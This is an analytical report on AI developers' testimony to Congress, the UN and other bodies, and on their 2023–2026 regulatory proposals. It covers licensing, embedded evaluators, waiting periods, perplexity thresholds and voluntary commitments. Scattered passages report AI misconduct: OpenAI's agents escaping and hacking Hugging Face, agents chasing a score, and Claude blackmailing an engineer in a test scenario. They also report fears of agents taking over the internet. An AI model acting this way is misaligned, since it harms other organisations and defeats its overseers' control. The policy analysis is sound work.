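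### Amodei's request for tests

Amodei testified before the same subcommittee on 25 July 2023, mostly about biological weapons. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether models could help with the steps that textbooks and search engines don't explain. The models could help with some steps, but incompletely and unreliably. He said there was a substantial risk that models would fill in the rest within two to three years.

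The *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D.* (2023) contains three recommendations. First, the United States should secure the AI supply chain, from chip-making machines to the trained models on companies' servers. Second, the law should require new models to pass safety tests at regular points during training and again before release, going further than the voluntary commitments seven companies had just made. Third, the government should pay for research on testing, because nobody yet knew how to find every dangerous ability in a model. Amodei proposed the standards agency NIST as the overseer. He warned that strict tests might substantially slow AI development, but said this "may be a necessary outcome".

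None of the recommendations involved an international body. Internationally, Amodei proposed keeping advanced chips away from adversaries to give America "breathing room" to impose strict standards on its own companies without losing its lead. This would address the competition problem by slowing China, without requiring its agreement.

The two scientists beside him went further. According to Tech Policy Press, Yoshua Bengio asked for national and international regulation, licences, and safety research in secure laboratories under multilateral oversight. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, supported an international coordinating body and recalling systems that break the rules. He also wanted a mandatory kill switch for any system that replicates itself or breaks into other computers, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face three years later.

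Former employees have also testified without their companies' approval. The witnesses at a Senate hearing in September 2024 included William Saunders, formerly of OpenAI; Margaret Mitchell, formerly of Google; and Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member (Hendrix, 2024). Saunders said he left because he had lost faith that OpenAI would make responsible decisions about AGI on its own.

### Evidence to the House of Lords

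Developers have lobbied other parliaments with different priorities. In 2023 the Communications and Digital Committee of Britain's House of Lords held an inquiry into large language models, the type of AI behind ChatGPT, and anyone could submit written evidence. In the best-known part of its submission, OpenAI wrote that it would be impossible to train leading models without copyrighted material.

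In its February 2024 report, the committee asked the government to make competition an explicit aim of AI policy. It also warned of regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the regulated firms instead of the public. The peers were therefore more suspicious of what the industry wanted than most senators had been in May 2023.

### "Disastrous"

Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025, before a largely friendly committee, according to Fortune (2025). He appeared with Lisa Su of the chip company AMD, Michael Intrator of the data-centre company CoreWeave, and Brad Smith of Microsoft. Cruz asked how harmful it would be to adopt a "heavy-handed prior approval" process like Europe's. Altman said it would be disastrous, and the other three broadly agreed (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Transcript*). Altman also said he was nervous about governments setting standards too early and wanted the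 industry to work them out first.

Altman was also less supportive than his fellow witnesses of having NIST set AI standards. When Senator Maria Cantwell asked all four whether the agency needed to do so, the other three said yes. Altman said "I don't think we need it" and then that it could be helpful, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senator Cantwell Q&A* (2025).

Altman's prepared statement, the *Testimony of Sam Altman* (2025), is mostly about infrastructure, including Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion in American data centres. It mentions neither licences nor an international regulator. Its international proposal is OpenAI for Countries, a programme in which OpenAI helps governments build data centres and they invest in Stargate in return. During questions, Altman said he wanted the whole world to use American technology, from the chips to the applications. In 2023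 he had described America's control over chips as leverage for getting other countries to accept common standards, whereas in 2025 he described the spread of American technology as the source of American influence.

Part of the contrast comes from Cruz's wording. When Altman explained "disastrous", he talked about access to data, chips and markets and did not mention safety tests. He told Senator Brian Schatz that self-regulation was not enough, and he agreed with Senator Amy Klobuchar that regulation should depend on risk. But the test he had requested in 2023, which a model would have to pass before release, is a form of prior approval. He did not try to exempt it, so he did reverse his position on that point.

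### Anthropic's testimony in 2025

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, testified in June 2025 to the House committee on competition with China's Communist Party, at a hearing called "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead". He said Anthropic expected transformative AI around the end of 2026 and wanted a federal solution. *Congress Asks Better Questions*, in the newsletter thezvi, describes how a routine session about China turned to loss of control. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat, played a clip from *The Matrix*. Neal Dunn, a Republican, asked about an Anthropic test scenario in which the company's model, Claude, tried to blackmail an engineer.

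In December 2025, Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic made chips the main point of his testimony to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. He called access to advanced chips and chip-making tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap (Chhabra, 2025). This was consistent with the supply-chain part of Amodei's 2023 testimony. Chip controls apply across borders, but one country imposes them on another, and they place no safety duty on American developers.

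### Congress in 2026

In 2026, Congress heard from AI developers more through private staff briefings than through public appearances by chief executives. In April, OpenAI and Anthropic each gave a classified briefing to staff of a House committee. The subjects included the security of critical infrastructure and Chinese copying of American models, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). OpenAI said it had held several such briefings with House and Senate committees that week.

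Sandra Joyce, who runs Google's threat intelligence work, testified publicly to a House cybersecurity subcommittee on 4 June, as did Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include OpenAI and Anthropic. *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026) also lists an executive from a security company and a policy analyst. Classified briefings let companies describe dangerous abilities in detail, but the public then has no record to compare with the companies' later conduct.

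After OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had hacked other organisations during tests, 29 House Democrats wrote to OpenAI on 10 August to ask how its agents had escaped, according to Reuters' *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* (2026). Lawmakers sent a similar letter to Anthropic. A separate letter to Speaker Mike Johnson, from the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026), asked the House to schedule open hearings with the chief executives immediately. It had 19 signatories, according to MLex's *AI CEOs should testify before Congress about security risks, House Democrats say* (2026). All were Democrats, who were then in the minority and could not call a hearing.

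### The Security Council

The UN Security Council can make decisions that bind every member state, but it is not a legislature. Company executives address its 15 members as invited speakers and then listen to the members' speeches, so nobody presses them with questions as a senator would.

At the Council's first meeting on AI, in July 2023, Clark argued that governments could not leave AI development to private companies alone and needed to be able to test models themselves. Amodei put the same emphasis on testing in his Senate testimony a week later.

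France convened another meeting on 23 September 2026, with Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. Amodei, who asked for the most, wanted agreements against using AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing models, better ways to verify what models can do, and international reporting of serious incidents, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). He also promised that Anthropic would "slow down as much as necessary" to make each new release safe. The promise has no deadline or measure, and Anthropic decides how much is necessary.

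Altman was more general. "We could lose control of the future to AI", he said, according to AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). He argued that "labs in San Francisco" could not make the most important decisions alone, and that accountable governments had to shape them. The Korea Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) quotes him as saying that countries that compete with and dislike each other had cooperated on powerful technologies before. He also warned that anyone who claims to be the only one who can be trusted with AI could use that belief "to justify almost anything else", according to Legit.ng's *AI CEOs warn UN council of dangers posed by unchecked artificial intelligence* (2026). Press accounts of the speech mention no licensing agency.

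Delangue, whose company Hugging Face had been attacked by OpenAI's agents, drew a different lesson. Mint's *AI at UNGA 2026* (2026) reports that Hugging Face defended itself with a Chinese model because it had fewer restrictions than comparable American tools. He concluded that the world needs open-source AI to defend itself. The case presents a difficulty for designing common safety standards, since restrictions meant to stop attackers had hindered a defender. His conclusion also fits Hugging Face's business of hosting open models.

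Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the Council that governments should not accept the companies' claim to be "trapped in a race", according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*. Developers often rely on this claim, but he said the race resulted from their own choices. The race models only partly support him, because one company's restraint would not necessarily end a race. But companies also choose whether to lobby for rules that would bind them all, and Altman's answers in 2025 reflect poorly on Altman in that respect.

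### Why the positions changed

| Speaker and subject | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman on approval before release | Licences for the most capable models, with mandatory tests and audits | A heavy-handed process would be "disastrous", but some policy is good | Accountable governments should shape the most important decisions |
| Altman on international rules | Standards with global effect, led by the United States | Worldwide use of American chips and models | Cooperation between rival countries |
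| Anthropic on approval before release | Amodei: mandatory tests during training and before release | Clark: a federal solution | Amodei: power for government to block dangerous models |
| Anthropic on international rules | Amodei: secure the chip supply chain; Clark: governments must not leave AI to companies | Chhabra: chip export controls | Amodei: common tests, verification, incident reporting and a bioweapons agreement |

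*We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) explains fairly well why Amodei's position changed. In it, he called for pacing, meaning deliberately slowing gains in capability so that safety work can keep up. He cited the Hugging Face hack and said that AI had begun to speed up its own development since roughly that summer. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. This fits his testimony, in which he accepted a slowdown as a side effect of strict tests but did not ask for one for its own sake. His June 2026 proposal, reported by PBS, that government should be able to "block or deter" dangerous models is also close to the mandatory tests he proposed in 2023.

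Evidence explains much less of Altman's change in 2025. He told Schatz that he had become more afraid of regulation going too far as he "learned more about how the world works", but gave no example. In 2023 he had said that licensing was for systems approaching AGI. In his 2025 statement he said he was confident that AGI would arrive during President Trump's term, which ends in January 2029, so by his 2023 standard the case for licensing had become more urgent.

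Politics fits the timing better, since the presidency and the Senate had changed hands and Trump had made removing barriers to AI a priority. Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025) noted that Altman gave the new message in the same building "with another political party in power". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, guessed that Altman was representing his business and fitting in with the mood. But Altman had volunteered the licensing idea in 2023, so he wasn't simply agreeing with whoever was in charge.

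OpenAI's commercial position had changed as well. ChatGPT had more than 500 million weekly users, and Stargate needed electricity, permits and chips that depended on government goodwill. A licensing delay would have hurt OpenAI more in 2025 than in 2023, when Altman joked that it was so short of chips that it would rather people used its products less. Altman also told the committee that America's lead over China was not large. He had political and commercial reasons to take the same position, and his testimony doesn't show how much each influenced him.

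Neither fully explains Altman's 2026 speech. Trump had told the General Assembly a day earlier that he rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI, so calling for international cooperation was not an obvious way to please the White House. The Hugging Face hack had given Altman new evidence of danger and a reason to repair his reputation. But his request was so vague that it committed him to little. The following evening he was among the technology executives at a White House dinner for Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping.

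### What lawmakers did with the testimony

Senators welcomed the 2023 requests. Durbin said he could not recall large companies ever coming to plead for regulation. Graham asked Altman whether an agency should be able to take away a company's licence, and Altman agreed. Kennedy asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer the rules, and Altman answered that he loved his current job. But Hirono could not picture a licensing scheme broad enough for the technology, and Durbin admitted that the Senate was designed to slow things down.

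Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, published a framework in September 2023 that called for licensing by an independent oversight body. Congress has not passed it or created the agency that Altman described. President Biden signed an executive order on AI that October, but the White House had already been negotiating directly with the companies, so the hearings probably contributed little to it. Trump later reversed much of Biden's policy.

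No law can be traced to the witnesses at the 2025 hearing either. Klobuchar discussed the Take It Down Act, which covers intimate images shared without consent, including AI-made ones, but both chambers had already passed it. In his opening statement, before any witness had spoken, Cruz announced a bill to relax rules for AI companies. He later cited the testimony as support, telling Fox Business, in *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz*, that all four witnesses had agreed that heavy-handed regulation would be disastrous.

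## What rules do the developers propose?

When senators question them, executives rarely explain in detail how a rule would work. They have done so in essays and policy papers, which came in quick succession in 2026. The plans published that summer deal mainly with testing models before release, while those from the autumn are meant to slow model development.

### OpenAI's plan of 2023

The oldest plan is OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which Altman and two other co-founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, posted on 22 May, six days after Altman first testified to the Senate. They thought AI might exceed experts in most fields within ten years and wanted special rules for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in nearly every field.

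Their main proposal was an international authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Any project above a certain threshold of capability or resources, such as computing power, would have to submit to it. The authority could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards and restrict deployment. Companies could adopt parts of this voluntarily at first, and individual countries could then enforce it. Projects below the threshold, including open-source ones, would need no licences or audits.

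The three also suggested that leading developers could agree to limit how much frontier capability grows each year. They rejected a complete stop, partly because it would take "something like a global surveillance regime" that might still fail. An authority that must find every large project also needs some surveillance, and they proposed tracking computing power and energy use. They did not say where the threshold should be or who would pay.

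Altman was still using the nuclear comparison in February 2026. He told the New Delhi summit that the world might need something like the IAEA that could respond quickly to change, according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026).

### Two plans for a federal law

On 2 June 2026 OpenAI published a blueprint for an American law that would require the government's AI testing centre, now called CAISSI, to evaluate frontier models before release. But the centre could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) concludes that the tests would therefore matter only to the extent that the centre had enough staff to meet its deadlines.

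OpenAI also wanted Congress to copy the main elements of the California, New York and Illinois safety laws into federal law and then override the states, which is called preemption. Khan's main worry is that this could leave a period with neither working state laws nor a working federal system, because Congress can cancel state laws at once, but there are no agreed tests yet for loss of control or for AI that improves itself.

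Eight days later, Amodei gave a different answer in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which compared frontier models to aircraft and proposed a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Qualified testers would check models above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse a release only because of those dangers.

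A separate framework by Anthropic (2026) gives the details. It covers companies that develop models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The EU's AI Act uses the same training threshold to presume that a model poses systemic risk. Covered companies would have to publish a risk report at least every six months and report serious incidents within 15 days.

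Within six months of the law's passage, each company would also need an outside evaluator, who would see the unredacted reports, use the company's best models and publish a review. A developer that chooses its own evaluator can look for a lenient one, so Anthropic suggests that a government agency could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random, and that a common industry fund could pay them. This would address the conflict of interest better than California's new law does, at least as its critics describe it.

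The framework's proposals for blocking models are milder than the comparison with aviation suggests. An airline can't carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until the FAA has certified it, but Anthropic proposes no equivalent certificate for models. It gives legislators a range of options in which an agency acts if a developer skips a required report, denies its evaluator enough time or access, or has deployed models that an assessment finds too dangerous. The agency could fine the developer, forbid further releases until the developer corrects the problem and, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. It might have to go to court first. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described Amodei's plan as a power to block releases from the first day, which fits his essay better than his company's framework.

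Amodei's case for putting this power into law is stronger because officials were already using it ad hoc. The administration restricted Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models in June and then intervened over OpenAI's GPT-5.6. A law could at least define the grounds for such decisions and let companies appeal them. This is why Amodei asks for protection against political favouritism.

### The G7 lunch and Altman's forum

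On 17 June executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind met heads of government at the G7 summit in France. Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026) reports that, over a lunch of several hours, they discussed an international forum, possibly led by the United States, that could set global standards for advanced models. The forum was the idea of OpenAI's Sam Altman, who was the first chief executive to speak. His colleague Chris Lehane told reporters afterwards that there had been "a coalescing". Much of this account comes from OpenAI, so it is weak evidence that any government committed itself.

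Altman called for a US-led international forum in the *Financial Times* on 1 July. It would set standards, provide impartial analysis of capabilities and risks, and make AI available "to nations and companies that participate and follow the rules", according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). Its members would include government representatives and independent technical experts. Altman also wanted it to protect against the commercial pressure that makes developers race unsafely.

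The forum would get its power from certifying countries and companies, because those outside it would risk losing access to frontier models and markets. Under the nuclear system, states similarly accept inspections in exchange for help with civilian nuclear technology. Altman pointed out that the IAEA began work in 1957, while the United States and the Soviet Union were building up their arsenals.

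According to SiliconANGLE, the comparison has a weakness because inspectors can measure what an enrichment plant produces but would learn much less from visiting a data centre. Analysts writing for the Brookings Institution, a think tank, advised the G7 to accept the industry's offer of help only if the resulting agreement was enforceable.

### Hassabis's standards body

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* on 14 July. It proposes a standards body for AI modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, industry-funded organisation that polices American stockbrokers under the supervision of a federal agency. The body's board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers. Industry would provide most of the money, because the body would need to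 hire excellent researchers and pay for large-scale tests.

The body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored above a threshold would count as "Frontier-class". Developers would share these models with the body up to 30 days before release. Testers would look for dangerous abilities in biology and hacking, signs of deception, and attempts to get around safeguards. They would update the tests perhaps every three months, and eventually write their own, which developers could not see in advance.

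Developers would share their models voluntarily at first. Once the tests proved effective, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. Hassabis also wrote that the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the situation became serious enough. He gave no date for the mandatory stage, though he told Axios that he wanted the body to be working before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026).

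The voluntary start makes this proposal weaker than FINRA, which nearly all brokers who deal with the public must join. It was also easier to support. Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised it, and Jack Clark of Anthropic called it "excellent". Kahn (2026) reported a week later in *A FINRA for AI?* that support was growing.

| | OpenAI, 2023 | Anthropic's framework | Altman's forum | Hassabis's body |
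|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the rules | An unspecified level of capability or resources | Over 10²⁵ operations, plus $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research | No figure in press accounts | Scores on the body's benchmarks |
| Who tests | The international authority | Independent evaluators, perhaps later a government agency | Experts would analyse capabilities and risks | The body, with federal agencies and national laboratories |
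| Who can say no | The authority | An agency or a court | The forum, by refusing access | Nobody at first, then the body |
| Who pays | Not stated | Government or a shared industry fund for evaluators | No details in press accounts | Mostly industry |
| Legal force | Voluntary, then national, then international | Binding national law | Conditions for taking part | Voluntary, then binding in the US |
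| Foreign models | Covered, if other states accept the authority | Covered as far as US law reaches | Covered, if the country or company takes part | Covered, whatever their origin |

A developer knows roughly how much computing power a training run will use before the run starts, so a law based on computing power can impose duties during training, whereas a benchmark can only classify a model that already exists. However, benchmarks cover a small company that builds a dangerous model cheaply, while Anthropic's revenue and spending tests would exempt it. Anthropic concedes that the computing power needed for a dangerous model may fall, and that a threshold based on abilities may then make more sense.

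### From testing to pacing

The Hugging Face hack in July turned the discussion to slowing AI development. Employees of frontier developers signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", and Leo Gao, a signatory at OpenAI, compared what was coming to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction" that developers had to slow down together. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) also reports that Altman said on a podcast that the industry might "have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to prepare.

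Amodei took up the phrase on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a plan in three steps. In the first, every frontier developer gives embedded evaluators, outside experts with employee-like access, a permanent place inside the company. They would check training as well as finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside some banks, and committed Anthropic to this step whether or not others followed. The evaluators would be free to publish their findings, within limits for security and confidentiality, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*

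Those limits matter because they can keep the public from fully checking a finding. METR used this kind of access to examine Anthropic's internal data and found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. But Anthropic withheld much of the supporting evidence for commercial reasons, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Still, Anthropic might never have published the finding itself.

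The second step is for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Competition law is an obstacle because it generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products. An article in Lawfare, a legal publication, argues that uncertainty about the law already discourages developers from cooperating on safety, and that a joint pause is the clearest example. Anthropic had said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, but without some government protection, its lawyers might advise against even arranging this. Amodei therefore wants limited exemptions for cooperation on safety.

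The third step is coordination with China and other authoritarian governments, which Amodei considers the hardest because they might break an agreement in secret.

None of these proposals would pause AI development. Amodei thinks that slowing down could gain an extra year or two before AI becomes critically dangerous, which researchers could use to make models safer. He prefers a system of checkpoints, in which a model that reached a certain level of ability would need evidence of particular safety properties before its developer could advance or deploy it.

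### The waiting period

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) turned these ideas into an outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The outline has five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing. The law would apply only to frontier companies. Government agencies or private testers they license would carry out the tests.

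Regulators could block training and internal use as well as release, according to Diario TI. This is a large change from June, when Anthropic did not ask for the power to stop training. The broader power would also have covered the unreleased research model behind most of the Hugging Face hack.

The speed limit concerns recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. Developers already do this with people in charge, and Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its systems, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Amodei wants to prevent models from building their successors without human involvement. Under his proposal, a developer that trained a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help develop the next one. A qualified agency could extend the wait, and safety research would be exempt.

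If every model helps to build the next, a rule requiring a 90-day wait would allow at most four new generations a year, and a 60-day wait would allow six. The 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted for itself would allow 26, so for now it hardly limits anything. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei said the delay could grow over time. Even a longer wait would only partly slow development, because it doesn't cap how much better each generation is, and the previous model can keep working on the next one in the meantime. The main value of the wait is that it guarantees people a few weeks to study a new model before the developer relies on it.

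To pace AI development, Amodei wants regulators to stop a developer from training or deploying models past certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security" (quoted in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). He rejects a cap on computing power. An agency such as CAISSI would set the thresholds. Amodei suggests no values, which leaves the most difficult decision to the agency.

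He also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm even if they comply. However, Anthropic's own draft bill, which became public in October, would have overridden state laws, according to TechCrunch reporting summarised by Diario TI.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) supports the positions on state law and liability but disputes the reasoning behind the plan. Amodei assumes that careful engineering and moderate caution can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz thinks this is mostly true of today's systems, but he considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate for superintelligence. If he is right, a 90-day wait would delay the problem without solving it.

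### Perplexity as a yardstick

A few hours after Amodei's proposal, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. It proposes that superintelligence should be limited in how capable it becomes relative to people, and that developers should show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. In 2023 Altman and Brockman had suggested limiting how much AI capabilities could grow each year. The new limit is on the gap between AI and human capabilities, so a developer could reach it quickly and then have to stop.

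For the first threshold, they want developers to show that they can monitor their models reliably, because more capable models have become harder to monitor. OpenAI's own alarm, for example, went off days after its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

A threshold needs a measure, and they propose perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A model reads a passage one piece at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next piece. If *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the probabilities it gave to the pieces that actually came next, then:

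perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

A model that gave probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 to four pieces has a perplexity of about 2.8, meaning it was roughly as uncertain as someone choosing between 2.8 equally likely options. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor scores 1. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the idea builds on an essay of 22 November by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who wanted developers to share measures of progress.

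Perplexity is useful because it is a single number and can keep falling after a model has answered every question on an ordinary benchmark. But two developers can compare their scores only if they test on the same text and neither has trained on it. Altman and Brockman also do not explain how to convert a score into a level of ability relative to people, which is what they want to limit.

Amodei welcomed perplexity as a step towards a common measure, according to Diario TI. A limit based on perplexity would miss some improvements, because perplexity measures only how well a model predicts text. Developers also improve models through reinforcement learning, training that rewards a model for successful results.

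If a rule limited only text prediction, developers could keep improving their models by rewarding them for completing tasks. This kind of training can teach a model to chase a score, as the agents at Hugging Face were doing. Altman and Brockman want to use perplexity "alongside other evaluations", and their proposal is much better if those evaluations measure what a finished model can do.

The larger difference between the two plans of 30 November is who enforces them. Amodei wants legislation, because one company that refuses to cooperate could endanger everyone. OpenAI's proposal relies on standards shared between developers and gives government no specific role, as Diario TI points out. OpenAI's plan may therefore be quicker to start, but nobody could punish a company that left, and the companies would face the problem with competition law that Amodei wants governments to solve.

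### One Chinese model under each plan

Suppose a Chinese company spends $1.5 billion a year on AI research and trains an open-weight model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The model scores as well as the best American ones and can help a novice attack computer networks. The company is about to release it.

Under OpenAI's 2023 plan, the international authority could inspect the company and restrict the release only if China had accepted its powers. Otherwise, it could do little except issue warnings.

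Anthropic's framework would count the company as a covered developer if American law applied to it. The agency could then fine it or forbid it to release further models in the United States. But a fine is hard to collect from a company with no American assets, and an order to restrict a model already in use would not affect copies already downloaded. If the company spent only $800 million on research and earned little from AI, the framework would not cover it, however dangerous its model was. Amodei proposes to deal with Chinese developers mostly outside this framework, through export controls on chips and a coalition of democracies.

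Hassabis deals with the case most directly. He writes that the rules could apply to models from any country, open or closed. In the voluntary stage, the company could ignore the body. In the mandatory stage, deploying an untested model in the United States would be illegal, so American cloud providers and businesses would probably stop using it, but hackers would not. The 30-day review would protect people everywhere only if the company submitted the model before publishing it, and a company that didn't care about American customers would have no reason to do so.

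Altman's forum would offer the company a certificate and access to American technology in return for following the rules. These benefits are worth less to a company that can already match American models. The company's open release would also weaken the forum's power over everyone else, because a country the forum had excluded could download the Chinese model for free.

The November proposals add little that would constrain this company. A waiting period in American law would not bind it, and neither would a standard it had not signed. Perplexity is slightly more useful here than for closed models because anyone with the weights can measure it, but by then the model is public. American officials can act on the sale and use of a foreign model, but the useful time to prevent harm is before release, when only the company and the Chinese government have control.

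### The industry's dissenters

Meta's Mark Zuckerberg made the fullest case for open release in a July 2024 letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He argued that open models are safer because more people can examine them, and that they stop a few companies from controlling the technology. He also doubted that closing American models would keep them from China, because Chinese spies could steal the weights. In July 2025, however, he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it made open.

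That same month Meta refused to sign the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. A year later Axios heard that Zuckerberg was writing his own memo on regulation. Meta has accepted softer commitments, including the White House accord of September 2026.

In Paris in June 2025, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, accused Amodei of believing that AI was so frightening that only Anthropic should build it, which Amodei denies. Huang argued that developers who want to make AI safe should work in the open, as medical researchers do, because outsiders cannot judge work done in secret. Nvidia sells chips to almost everyone who trains models, so it would lose from a slowdown, but Huang's argument about secrecy doesn't depend on that. The plans for outside testers partly address his objection to secrecy.

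Smaller companies worry about the regulator. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, called Amodei's November essay the smartest version of a very dangerous idea. According to Freedom Bunker, he objected that Amodei had written pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who would have a kill switch over it. He also expected companies with large legal teams to write the rules and keep others out.

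The complaint about officials is too strong a description of Anthropic's position, since the June framework includes court review and strict limits on the agency's discretion. But the powers Amodei asked for in November are much wider and need stronger safeguards.

The complaint about costs also has some merit. Khan compares the tests and audits in OpenAI's blueprint to a toll that a start-up must pay just as it reaches the frontier. The size of that burden depends on the plan. Anthropic's spending and revenue thresholds would exempt almost every start-up. Hassabis's plan has milder powers, but its benchmarks would cover a small company that had built an unusually good model cheaply, so a talented start-up has more reason to fear it.

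Open-weight developers have a more basic difficulty. They could not obey an order to restrict a deployed model, because they cannot recall the copies that people have downloaded. A cautious developer might respond by not releasing its best models openly, which would be a loss for defenders such as Hugging Face. For open models, nearly all the protection has to come from testing before release. A longer review than Hassabis's 30 days, paid for by the industry fund, would be easier to justify for these models than a power to recall them.

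## What happens when companies make voluntary commitments?

Several of the developers' plans, including the authority OpenAI proposed in 2023 and Hassabis's standards body, begin with a stage of voluntary compliance. American policy on frontier models has depended mostly on voluntary commitments since 2023. A company can sign one within weeks, without a vote by any legislature, and the people who draft them know which tests are possible. House Speaker Mike Johnson appealed to this expertise in September 2026, when he said that Congress was "less qualified than the people who are pushing this frontier", according to a CNN report carried by Scripps News.

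Voluntary commitments can gain legal force in several ways. A legislature can write them into law, as California did in 2025 when it required large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it or face fines. Companies had promised much the same in Seoul a year earlier. A regulator can accept a voluntary document as a way to show compliance, as the European Commission does with its code of practice. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company whose public statements mislead consumers. But voluntary commitments can also delay a law if they lead a government to think it is unnecessary.

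### The promises of 2023 and 2024

On 21 July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the Biden White House. They promised to have insiders and outsiders attack their models in search of flaws (red-teaming) and to protect unreleased model weights from theft. They also agreed to share information about risks, let outsiders report vulnerabilities, help users recognise AI-generated content, and publish what their models could and couldn't do. The last two commitments were to research the technology's risks to society and to use AI on problems such as disease. Nine more companies signed later.

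The commitments applied only to models more powerful than those already on the market, and they had no deadlines. The companies meant to keep them until a law covered the same issues. Anyone could check whether a company had published a report on a model, but outsiders could not inspect the company's security or find out what it had told its rivals.

Days later, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum to develop safety practices together. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024, and in 2025 the members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. The Forum gives competitors a place to compare methods, but its members fund it and it cannot discipline them.

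The commitments that 16 companies, including China's Zhipu AI, made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 were easier to check. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, with thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable without safeguards. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. Anyone could see whether a company had published its framework by the deadline, although each company chose its own thresholds.

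The frameworks were due by the Paris summit of February 2025, where governments could have reviewed them together. Transformer's *Leaked* reported that the draft summit statement did not build on any of the earlier commitments. Olson wrote in *Paris AI summit's pinky promises aren't enough to keep us safe* that the final text focused more on economic opportunity than safety. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute told Olson that the summit should have turned the voluntary commitments into mandatory pre-release tests.

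The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris statement. Britain complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* suggested that Britain's refusal could mean it was willing to defend what the Bletchley summit had begun. The following month, METR counted 12 companies with published frameworks, while 20 had signed the Seoul commitments.

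### How well companies kept their promises

The most detailed study of the 2023 promises is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues. They scored all 16 signatories against a rubric based on the eight commitments, using only what each company had made public. OpenAI came first with 83%, but the average was a little over half. The lowest scores were for protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies got zero.

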